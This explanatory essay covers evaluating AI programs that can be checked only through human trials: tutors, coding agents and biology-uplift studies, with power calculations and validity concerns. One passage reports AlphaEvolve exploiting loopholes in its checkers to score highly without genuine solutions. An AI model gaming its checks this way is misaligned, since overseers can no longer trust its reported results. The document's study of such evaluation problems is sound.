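# Evaluating AI programs when the only real check is a costly trial with people

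## Why some programs can be checked only by trying them on people

Evaluating an AI program means finding out whether it does its intended job. If the job is sorting lists, a computer can run the program on a thousand lists and compare the results with the right answers in under a second. But a chatbot meant to help patients choose care, or a tutoring program meant to raise exam scores, has to change what happens to people. The direct way to test this is a human trial, an experiment in which some people use the program, others do not, and researchers compare how the two groups fare. Trials take weeks or years and need participants, staff and money, so developers often use cheaper substitutes.

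A *candidate program* is a model, prompt, policy or piece of software proposed as a solution but not yet shown to work. A *checker* is any procedure for assessing whether, or how well, a candidate solves the task. *Ground truth* is the outcome that defines success. A *proxy* is any score that is easier to obtain than ground truth and is used in its place, such as an expert's rating of a lesson plan.

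Suppose a school gives its students an AI tutor, hoping to raise their scores on an exam a year later. The ground truth is the difference between the scores they get and the scores they would have got without the tutor. Nobody can observe the second set of scores, so a trial needs a comparison group.

### The generate-and-check loop

Many AI systems that write software or search for mathematical results work in a loop. A generator, usually a large language model (LLM), proposes candidates, a checker scores them, and the generator builds on the best ones in the next round. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) calls this pattern "generate–evaluate–select". It recommends freezing the tasks, random seeds and budgets before each round, so that a new candidate and its parent face the same test, and not adopting a candidate because of one lucky run.

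AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, shows how much this loop can achieve when checking a program costs little. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. In most of them, the goal is to find an object, such as a packing of shapes or a set of points, that scores as well as possible on some numerical measure. The system keeps a population of programs. An LLM rewrites some of the better ones, and fixed code runs and scores each new program. Each program is usually a search procedure that gets a set time, for example 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, so one call to the LLM can start a search through millions of objects. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. On an inequality from additive combinatorics that was easy to score, a cheap model beat the best published bound for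 a few dollars in LLM fees.

### Code and a tutor, step by step

Repairing software fits this loop well. A developer gives a coding agent (an LLM that can read files and run commands) a repository and a description of a bug, and the agent writes a patch. The checker applies the patch to a fresh copy of the repository, in an isolated environment with the right version of every library. It then runs unit tests that the agent has not seen. Each test feeds the program an input and compares the output with the expected one. The checker returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

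In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) timed 7,680 attempts at this kind of task under three checkers. The agent took 2,308 seconds on average to produce a patch, and checking added between 41 and 180 seconds. The slowest checker was an AI reviewer that explores the repository and never runs the tests. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) reports $105,933 in agent fees for 28,801 runs on a benchmark for agents that work at a command line, or about $3.70 a run. Those fees cover producing the attempts, and judging them adds only computer time. Runs can also happen in parallel, and the training set-up in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) has 128 isolated environments working at once. With the slowest checker above, one environment could complete about 1,040 rounds of writing and checking in 30 days, and 128 could complete about 133,000.

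Most of the work is building the environment and writing the tests at the start. Zeng and colleagues note that even advanced automated pipelines can do this for only a limited share of repositories.

Unit tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require implementation details that the instructions never mention. Others barely test the requested feature, so incomplete code passes. Rerunning such a test does not help, because it gives the same wrong result each time.

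To test the tutor, researchers instead recruit students, obtain consent and give everyone a test to measure their starting level. They assign students at random to use the tutor or to study as usual. Over the next year, some students use it, some ignore it and some leave the school. The researchers then compare the two groups' average exam results. The trial produces one estimate, with a margin of error, of how much one candidate program changes those results.

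*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) shows the scale of a trial for a much easier version of the question. It measured how much students improved on questions in the style of the GRE, a US admission test for graduate school, straight after one hour of tutoring. The researchers invited about 70,000 students and, over two months, gathered usable data from 2,383, whom they divided among 13 AI tutors, human tutors and a control group that watched unrelated videos. Each session, including a test before and after, lasted about two and a half hours, so the 2,469 sessions took more than 6,000 hours of students' time. At an assumed $15 an hour, that comes to more than $90,000, or around $7,000 for each AI tutor. Computing for the cheapest tutor cost under 7 cents a session.

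Thirteen candidates in two months is six or seven a month, but if the outcome is an exam a year away, no checks are finished in the first month. A rich developer could run many year-long trials at once, so the delay doesn't necessarily limit the number of candidates, but it does limit the number of rounds. AlphaEvolve builds each generation on the best programs from the last, and if a tutoring program were improved this way using exam results, there would be only one generation a year.

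Trial results are also uncertain. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor called Medly with students preparing for GCSE science, exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Students who had the tutor scored 2.56 marks higher than the others, or 0.33 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 0.48 SD, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit or one more than twice as large. Of the 929 students who sat the first test, only 644 sat the second, and more dropped out of the control group (33.2%) than the tutor group (27.7%). If weaker or keener students were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the estimate is biased, and a bigger sample would not fix that.

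A large supply of candidates is also worth less when each one is expensive to check. Cunningham (2025) sketches this in *LLM verification* with a standard economic model of search. Somebody has *n* ideas of unknown value and can pay a cost *c* to learn the true value of any one of them. They should keep checking until the best idea so far is worth at least σ, the value at which the expected gain from one more check equals *c*. In the simplest case, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ = 1 − √(2*c*) and the search is worth σ − σⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1) on average. Increasing the number of ideas from one to a hundred raises that average from 0.495 to 0.90 when a check costs 0.005, but only from 0.18 to 0.20 when a check costs 0.32. LLMs can now produce candidate tutors at almost no cost, but under this model the extra candidates add little value while checks remain expensive.

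### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, coined "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional" to the ease of checking solutions to it. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable.

| Property | Code with unit tests | Tutor with an exam a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Mostly, where the tests match the instructions | Yes, if everyone accepts the exam as the measure |
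| Fast: a check takes seconds | Seconds to minutes | A year |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes, given enough computers | Only with a fresh group of students for each candidate |
| Low noise: the score tracks quality closely | Repeatable, with some built-in errors | Wide margins of error, plus dropouts |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Pass or fail, though a pass rate over many attempts gives a scale | Marks give a scale, but noise hides small differences |

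Tests of the tutor are slow, hard to run at scale and noisy. In principle they give a continuous score, but that is of little use for ranking two tutors when the margin of error is wider than the gap between them. In a similar example from Wei, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to learn whether it does a population any good.

He also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for code. There is no obvious equivalent for the tutor, because an answer key for tutoring would have to list the explanations that lead a particular student to remember the material next summer, and nobody knows which ones those are.

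"Proportional" is a figure of speech, since verifiability has no unit. Wei's evidence is also weaker than it looks. He cites AI having solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, but he also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular. Benchmark designers screen for these properties. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks, tells authors to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". *Benchmarking Real Work* criticizes existing evaluations for containing too few tasks whose results are hard to judge. The benchmark record therefore supports the claim that AI gets good at checkable tasks, but it contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

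The mechanism behind the law is easier to defend, and is clearest in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and adjusts to make high-scoring attempts more likely. With verifiable rewards, the scores come from a checker instead of human raters or a second model that imitates them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains. In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each score is measured by how many standard deviations it falls above or below the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, each pass counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58, and the model shifts towards what it did in the two passing attempts. This method requires many checks. One training run in *Automating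 Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) made an estimated 199,662 calls to an automatic program verifier. At the StudentBench pace of 13 tutors every two months, that many human checks would take about 2,500 years.

Using a fast checker is also risky, because the loop optimises whatever the checker measures. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in checkers to get high scores without genuine solutions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and recommends keeping human feedback for subjective tasks. A separate question is whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to tutoring.

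### What makes a check hard

"Hard to verify" can mean that a check is expensive, slow, or too dangerous to run, or that people disagree about what would count as success.

Expensive checks are often slow, but not always. The one-hour GRE study was expensive but fairly quick, and more money would have paid for more students and a more precise result. A forecast about next year's election costs nothing to check, but spending money won't produce the answer any sooner. Checking the tutor is both expensive and slow. Northcutt and colleagues say they measured only immediate gains because following a large sample for months costs more, and because new models can make the tutors outdated before the results appear.

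Other trials are dangerous to the people who take part. A trial of a chatbot that advises patients on drug doses could establish whether the advice is safe, but if it isn't, some participants will be harmed. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* raises a larger version of the problem. A company can test speech recognition software before putting it into a product, but testing a powerful AI system before release doesn't straightforwardly show whether the world will be safe once the system is in use. The only direct check would be to release it and see.

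In all these cases, people know what outcome they want but have trouble observing it. If they disagree about the outcome, they have to choose one before a trial can measure it. For example, a school that wants its pupils to be "well educated" has to settle on something like an exam score and accept that the exam leaves out part of what it wanted. Human trials and their substitutes deal with cost, delay and danger, but they don't resolve disagreement about the goal.

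How hard a task looks to check can also depend on the quality of the attempts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares 12 models from three years of development on the same research-reproduction task. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, and the task would have looked uncheckable at the time.

### Why reading the program does not settle it

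An expert could read the tutor's instructions, or a few hundred of its conversations, and judge whether it teaches well. That would take days, whereas the trial takes a year.

This sort of inspection can work for code because whether a function returns the right output is a property of the function. Whether a tutor raises exam scores also depends on the students, who may skip the exercises, copy the answers, or get bored and close the program. Even a clear and correct explanation doesn't help a student who has stopped reading. Cunningham makes a related distinction between properties whose ground truth is human judgment and properties whose ground truth lies out in the world. Whether a joke is funny is the first kind, and a reader can judge it on the spot.

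Northcutt and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence on the same AI tutors. In a second study, 51 expert human tutors compared AI-written lesson plans and practice problems in 2,028 paired reviews. The researchers also scored transcripts for six teaching behaviours, such as asking the student to explain. These ratings clearly separated the models, but some models that rated poorly still produced learning gains at the level of human tutors. The researchers suspect that reply speed, which an expert cannot judge by reading a lesson plan, explains part of this mismatch. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains.

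This evidence is only suggestive. The analysis of reply speed was exploratory, and the same links were not statistically significant in the verbal sessions. Each AI tutor had only around 160 sessions, so noise in the measured gains could explain some of the mismatch. Students were also tested on the same day, and experts might be better at predicting what students remember a year later. Still, it would be rash to treat the experts' ranking of the materials as a ranking of the tutors by how much students learn. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Northcutt and colleagues cite, supports this caution. AI help without guardrails improved students' performance in mathematics practice, so a reviewer watching those sessions would have seen students doing well, but it lowered their performance once the help was gone.

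### Is checking easier than solving?

The idea of asking an AI for a good tutor and then confirming that it is good relies on a common intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is true of Sudoku and passwords. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and most believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve.

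John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), argues that the intuition that checking is easier than solving rests on a selected sample. NP by definition contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it shows only that checking is easier than solving among those problems. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

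Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people get the intuition from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and a customer can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. A buyer also doesn't have to judge every possible case. If it is unclear whether a delivered program stops, the buyer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

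Wentworth answered that sending work back fails when the supplier is in effect searching for things that fool the buyer. Peer review looks easy because reviewers need not catch every error. Christiano countered that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. For example, anyone who claims that software has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Wentworth was not persuaded, arguing that people would mostly fail to notice the flaws that nobody can confirm. He gave jury trials as a case where pointing out the error often does not settle the matter. A third participant pointed out that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, with a free choice of what counts as a proof, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem.

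The tutor is a plain example in favor of Wentworth's side, and it involves no adversary. The StudentBench tutors ran on two prompts and very little software, and six of them passed a statistical test of equivalence with human tutors (without a correction for running many such tests). Making a tutor that works for an hour was apparently easy, and most of the effort went into finding out that it worked. Christiano's remedy of sending back anything doubtful is little help here, because a reader can confirm only that the tutor reads well. The technical point does not help the buyer either, because students' future exam results are not a computation that a checker could redo. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has a category that fits better, tasks that are easy to check given some extra information, just as a problem in NP is easy to check given the solution. For the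 tutor, that information is the exam results, which arrive a year late.

Christiano's point about flaws still holds. If a tutor marks a correct answer wrong, anyone who knows the mathematics can confirm the mistake in a minute. Students in StudentBench disputed about 11% of one model's answers to practice problems in mathematics. Checks like this are cheap and can rule out bad candidates early. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that, in general, failing a check of this type is evidence that the candidate is wrong, while passing means only that none of the listed faults turned up. A tutor can therefore pass every such check without raising exam scores.

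## How a human trial checks a program, and what it can detect

In a human trial, the people who get the program form the *treatment arm*, and the others form the *control arm*. AI researchers call a trial an *uplift study* when it measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, although some uplift studies find that the AI doesn't help. The *effect size* is the difference the program makes, which researchers give in percentage points or in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome.

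### The steps of a trial

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers must decide what to measure and what to compare the tutor with. "Exam scores a year later" doesn't specify which exam, or what the control arm does during that year. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. Some studies gave the control arm only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts to consult. A tutor that beats studying alone might not beat a free chatbot, so an effect size means little unless readers know what the control arm used.

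Next, the researchers choose one *primary outcome*, write down how they will analyse it, and post the dated plan on a public registry. They do this because an exam produces many numbers, such as the total, a mark for each topic, the pass rate and separate results for boys and girls. If someone checks 20 independent outcomes for a tutor that does nothing, on average one will pass the usual 5% test by luck. A registered plan shows readers which comparison the researchers picked before they saw the results.

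Most teams then recruit whoever is eligible, willing and within reach. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study AI in legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. The results could still be valid for law students.

After students have enrolled and sat a starting test, software randomly assigns each one to an arm. The staff who enrol students should not be able to see or predict the next assignment, because a teacher who can may steer keen students towards the tutor.

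Random assignment solves a specific problem. Call the exam score that a student would get without the tutor *Y*(0). If students chose for themselves whether to use the tutor, the gap between users and non-users would be:

observed gap = average effect on users + (average *Y*(0) of users − average *Y*(0) of non-users)

The part in brackets is the gap that would have existed without any tutor. If keen students are more likely to sign up, this gap is positive, and a useless tutor looks effective. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as past grades, but not for those they haven't, such as having a pushy parent. Random assignment balances both kinds of trait on average, so the gap averages zero. Chance still leaves the groups slightly different in any single trial, but statisticians know how large such differences tend to be and use this to calculate a margin of error.

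Randomisation doesn't protect a trial from what happens after students are assigned. During the year, a control student can use a chatbot at home, or a friend in the treatment arm can pass on the tutor's explanations. Both tend to shrink the measured gap between the arms. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with drug trials, where people in the control arm usually can't get the drug. To limit the problem, researchers can lend out restricted laptops, monitor use, or assign whole classes instead of individual students. They also need to know whether the developer has updated the model during the trial.

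Exam markers should not know which students had the tutor, since knowing could make them generous or harsh. It is usually impossible to hide this from the students, and their expectations may change how hard they work, so the measured effect includes the effect of those expectations as well as that of the teaching. A school might not mind, because its own pupils will also know that they have an AI tutor.

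When the researchers compare the two arms, the standard rule is to count every student in the arm they were randomly assigned to, including those who never opened the tutor. Dropping the non-users would leave the more diligent students in the treatment arm and bring back the bias that randomisation removed.

### How many people a trial needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Researchers use it to decide how many people to recruit.

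Suppose each arm has *n* students, and measure scores in SD. The gap between the two averages varies by luck, with a typical error (the standard error) of √(2/*n*). By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. A tutor with no effect would produce a gap that large in 5% of trials. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would fall short of the line and miss it. For 80% of trials to clear the line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives the usual formula for the number of people in each arm:

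n = 2(z_alpha + z_power)² / d²

Here z_alpha is 1.96 and z_power is 0.84. For an effect of 0.2 SD, the formula gives 2 × 2.80² / 0.2², or about 390 people per arm. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%, which makes a useless program ten times less likely to pass by luck.

| True effect | People per arm, 5% threshold | People per arm, 0.5% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
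| 0.4 SD | 100 | 170 |
| 0.3 SD | 170 | 300 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 670 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 2,660 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 10,700 |

The formula divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the number of students needed. This makes it much harder to compare two good tutors than to show that either of them works. If tutor A raises exam scores by 0.20 SD and tutor B by 0.25 SD, about 390 students per arm are enough to show that A beats ordinary study, and 250 are enough for B. Showing that B beats A requires detecting a difference of 0.05 SD, which takes 6,300 students per arm. With about 160 sessions for each AI tutor, StudentBench could reliably separate two tutors only if their effects differed by about 0.31 SD or more.

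A trial can detect an effect without measuring its size precisely. With 390 students per arm, the 95% margin of error is ±0.14 SD, so an estimate of 0.20 SD would have a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.34 SD.

Real trials depart from the formula in several ways, and textbook corrections show how much each one matters when the target is 0.2 SD:

- If the starting test has a correlation of 0.7 with the final exam, adjusting for it removes about half the variation, and 200 students per arm are enough.
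- If 30% of students drop out, the researchers have to recruit 560 per arm to finish with 390.
- If half the treatment arm never uses the tutor and gains nothing from it, the average effect falls to 0.1 SD and the trial needs 1,570 per arm.
- If the researchers assign whole classes, they learn less from each student, because classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates, the requirement rises 3.4 times, to about 1,330 per arm.
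- If the researchers record only whether each student scored above the control arm's midpoint, and discard the marks, they need about 620 per arm.

Most uplift studies are far smaller than this. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study of that median size, split into two arms of 55, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 SD or more, well above the 0.33 SD that the Medly trial found for its GCSE tutor.

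Significant results from small trials also tend to overstate the effect. With 55 people per arm, an estimate must exceed 0.37 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, every significant result in the tutor's favor will be at least 1.8 times the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is a reason to be cautious about large effects reported in small trials.

### The Active Site trial

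A sample-size calculation can also go wrong because its inputs are guesses, as happened in a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects work in biology. AI models had begun to beat experts on written biology questions, raising concern that they might help beginners acquire dangerous laboratory skills. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI made beginners better at laboratory work.

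The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with stated goals and a full set of equipment but no instructions. Three of the tasks made up a core workflow, a harmless stand-in for the work of producing a virus. The primary outcome was completing all three.

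The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the treatment arm, which could use the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to the control arm, which could use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to an arm, so the training could not create a difference between the arms.

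The team took unusual care to prevent bias. An independent statistician made the assignments from a public source of random numbers, at times registered beforehand, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result. The study's laptops and network blocked AI tools for the control arm. In exit surveys, four of the control arm's 76 members admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed no conclusion. Two couriers collected the participants' samples under code numbers, and the team mixed the arms' samples together before scoring them. The researchers changed the planned statistical test and lowered the pass mark on one task, but they did so before they knew who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen the changes to favor either side.

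Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. On those assumptions, about 75 people per arm gave 90% power in a one-sided test for a benefit. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 of them before the results were known. Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among them expected 30% and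 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

How large a trial would it take to detect such a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%? For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number per arm is:

n = (z_alpha + z_power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The answer is about 320 people per arm, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Although a null result from such a trial is poor evidence that AI makes no difference, it is good evidence against the jump the planners had in mind, because four successes in 77 would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were near 27% or 40%.

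The other outcomes lean towards a benefit. The AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was on one of the core tasks, which 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm completed (*p* = 0.059, just short of significance). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, *p* = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because it selects people by what they did after assignment and is one of several tests that were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but the steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

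Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The interval's upper limit matches that of the primary result, but comes from a different calculation.) The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, so it works better as a prediction to test in a future trial than as a finding. All the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

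### What a trial costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent about $12,400 per participant to answer one question, whether access to a set of AI models helps. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which puts the cost at around $80 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 320 people per arm would cost nearly $8 million. METR notes that most of the costs were fixed, such as designing and piloting the tasks, so the real figure would be lower.

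METR argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume, and that skilled staff are harder to find. It puts the cost of creating two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, which makes the trial's cost look ordinary. But a benchmark can be rerun on next month's model for little more than computing fees. One expert in Paskov and colleagues described reviewers asking for results on another model, which would have meant recruiting a new group of people. METR replies that models now outgrow most benchmarks within months, so trials and benchmarks are closer in cost per year of useful life than they seem.

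METR also says that once participants are in place, it is easy to give them another AI model. That is true if the trial is testing whether AI in general helps them. A trial testing which of two models helps more needs a separate arm for each, with enough participants to detect what may be a small difference.

### Stricter thresholds or richer description

Because large trials are expensive, researchers disagree about what a smaller one should try to achieve. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It recommends a *p*-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI causes some effect. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the program had no effect. At 80% power, the stricter limit requires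 about 1.7 times as many participants.

The argument for the 0.005 limit is that false findings in a young field can set bad precedents. Imagine trials of 100 new tutors, of which ten work and 90 do nothing. With 80% power, the trials will find about eight of the ten that work. At the 0.05 limit, about two of the useless tutors will also appear to help, so roughly a fifth of the apparent successes are false. At 0.005, that share falls below 3%. The guidelines also cite large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences, in which only about half of published claims held up with new data and effects in the repeat studies were typically less than half the original size. The guidelines allow a looser limit for direct replications and for very large registered trials.

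The guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD when there are no earlier results to go on. They call this conservative, but a tutor's true effect may be smaller. A trial designed to detect 0.3 SD at the stricter limit needs about 300 students per arm, and it would have only a 35% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD. Testing whether the tutor helps weak students more than strong ones means comparing two effects, each measured on half the students, so detecting a difference as large as the main effect takes about four times the sample.

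Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reached nearly the opposite view after a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favor about a quarter of the time. No result from ten people could have met the 0.005 limit, because even if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded and all five without it had failed, a standard two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.008.

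Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to divide a task into segments, let everyone try each segment, and record participants' mistakes and how they use the AI. While preparing the study, they saw an earlier version of the AI tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, an error that a pass rate would not have revealed.

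Their point about variation between people is not a good reason to give up on testing. The sample-size formula already accounts for this variation through the SD. More variation means a larger trial, but randomisation keeps the comparison fair however much people differ. Their rule for choosing a sample size is also shaky, because it treats the chance of giving up as if it were the chance of succeeding. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failed attempt, they suggest at least 100 people in the treatment arm, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, an event with a 1% chance per person has only a 63% chance of occurring at least once, and a single success would not show that the AI caused it.

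Their argument about what the results are for is stronger. In research into how AI changes people's behavior, they say, nobody yet needs a single yes-or-no answer. Similarly, a developer trying to improve a tutor may learn more from watching 20 students get stuck than from an average score. But a school deciding whether to buy the tutor needs to know whether it raises scores, which descriptions of students using it can't establish.

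A trial can combine the two. The 33 guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, and Active Site collected detailed records alongside its pass rates. Its transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks. Two fifths of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, and their belief that it was helping fell over the weeks, while belief that AI would have helped grew in the control arm. These records suggest reasons why models that do well on written questions helped beginners so little, although they cannot show which reason mattered most. Detailed measurement can also add statistical power, because a record of how far each person got holds more information than a pass or fail, especially when 94% of people fail.

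In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI safety tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accept that cost may force researchers to run small studies and that these can still be valuable, but they want researchers to report what each study lacked the power to show. For a tutor trial with 55 students in each arm, researchers would say that the trial could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 SD, and that a non-significant result is no reason to conclude that the tutor doesn't work.

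## How far a trial's result carries when the AI, its users or the setting changes

A large enough trial measures how much one version of an AI tutor helped the students who took part, compared with whatever the control group was doing. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor wants to know how much the version on sale next year will help its own pupils. Researchers use three kinds of validity to describe why the trial's result may not predict the school's.

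*Construct validity* is how well the parts of a trial match the ideas they stand for. If researchers want to know whether the tutor improves understanding of science, but the exam mostly rewards memorised definitions, a real gain in marks may be only weak evidence of better understanding. The treatment and the control must also match their labels. For example, a control arm that studied without the internet is a poor match for "ordinary study".

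*Internal validity* is whether the program caused the measured difference among the people in the trial. Random assignment provides most of it, but it can weaken later if people drop out or if those in one arm are exposed to what the other arm receives.

*External validity* is whether an effect found in a trial also holds for other people, places and outcomes. An AI tutor that works for keen volunteers may do nothing for pupils who avoid asking for help.

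Paskov and colleagues point out in their interview study that strengthening one kind of validity often weakens another. Supervised sessions on locked laptops protect internal validity by keeping the control group from using AI, but few schools work that way.

### What can change during a trial and after it

Companies update their models even during experiments on them. One of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed was working on a cybersecurity study when the chosen model began to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

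If an update during the trial reaches only some of the treatment arm, the trial mixes two treatments. If it reaches everyone in that arm on the same day, the comparison with the control arm stays fair, but the estimate describes a blend of the two versions. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of the second kind in Sierra Leone, in which students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. If students learned twice as much per week with the newer model, the measured gain would be a third higher than nine weeks with the old model would have produced, and a third lower than nine weeks with the new one. Google chose not to freeze the model, because an ordinary classroom would also use the latest version.

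Control participants can also use AI anyway. If a chatbot at home helps as much as the tutor, then:

measured effect = (share of treatment arm using AI − share of control arm using AI) × effect of using it

Suppose that using AI raises scores by 0.20 SD, and that 90% of the treatment arm and 40% of the control arm use it. The trial would then measure an effect of 0.10 SD. That is close to what a school would gain from buying the tutor if its pupils already use free chatbots, but it is only half the effect of using AI, which is what a researcher needs to know when asking whether AI tutoring works at all.

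Users become more skilled, too. One interviewee expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of practice. Another complained that people confuse how well users can use an AI now with how well they will use it a few years after its release. Researchers can train everyone before the trial, as Active Site did, but the result then applies to trained users. With an AI tutor, it isn't even clear whether experience helps or hurts learning. After a year, pupils may ask better questions, or they may have learned how to get the tutor to do their homework.

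Even if the tutor and its users stay the same, the alternative may improve. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the *control*, the comparison group inside a study, from the *baseline*, the reference point people use when they interpret the result later. If the tutor beats ordinary study by 0.20 SD in this year's trial, and free chatbots then improve ordinary study by 0.15 SD over the next two years, the tutor's advantage falls to 0.05 SD even though the trial was sound.

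A newer model may replace the tested one before the trial's result appears. Treating the old result as a minimum for the new model, on the assumption that models only get better, is reasonable for tasks where the AI's answer is the product. It is risky for a tutor, because a model that gives better answers doesn't necessarily leave students knowing more.

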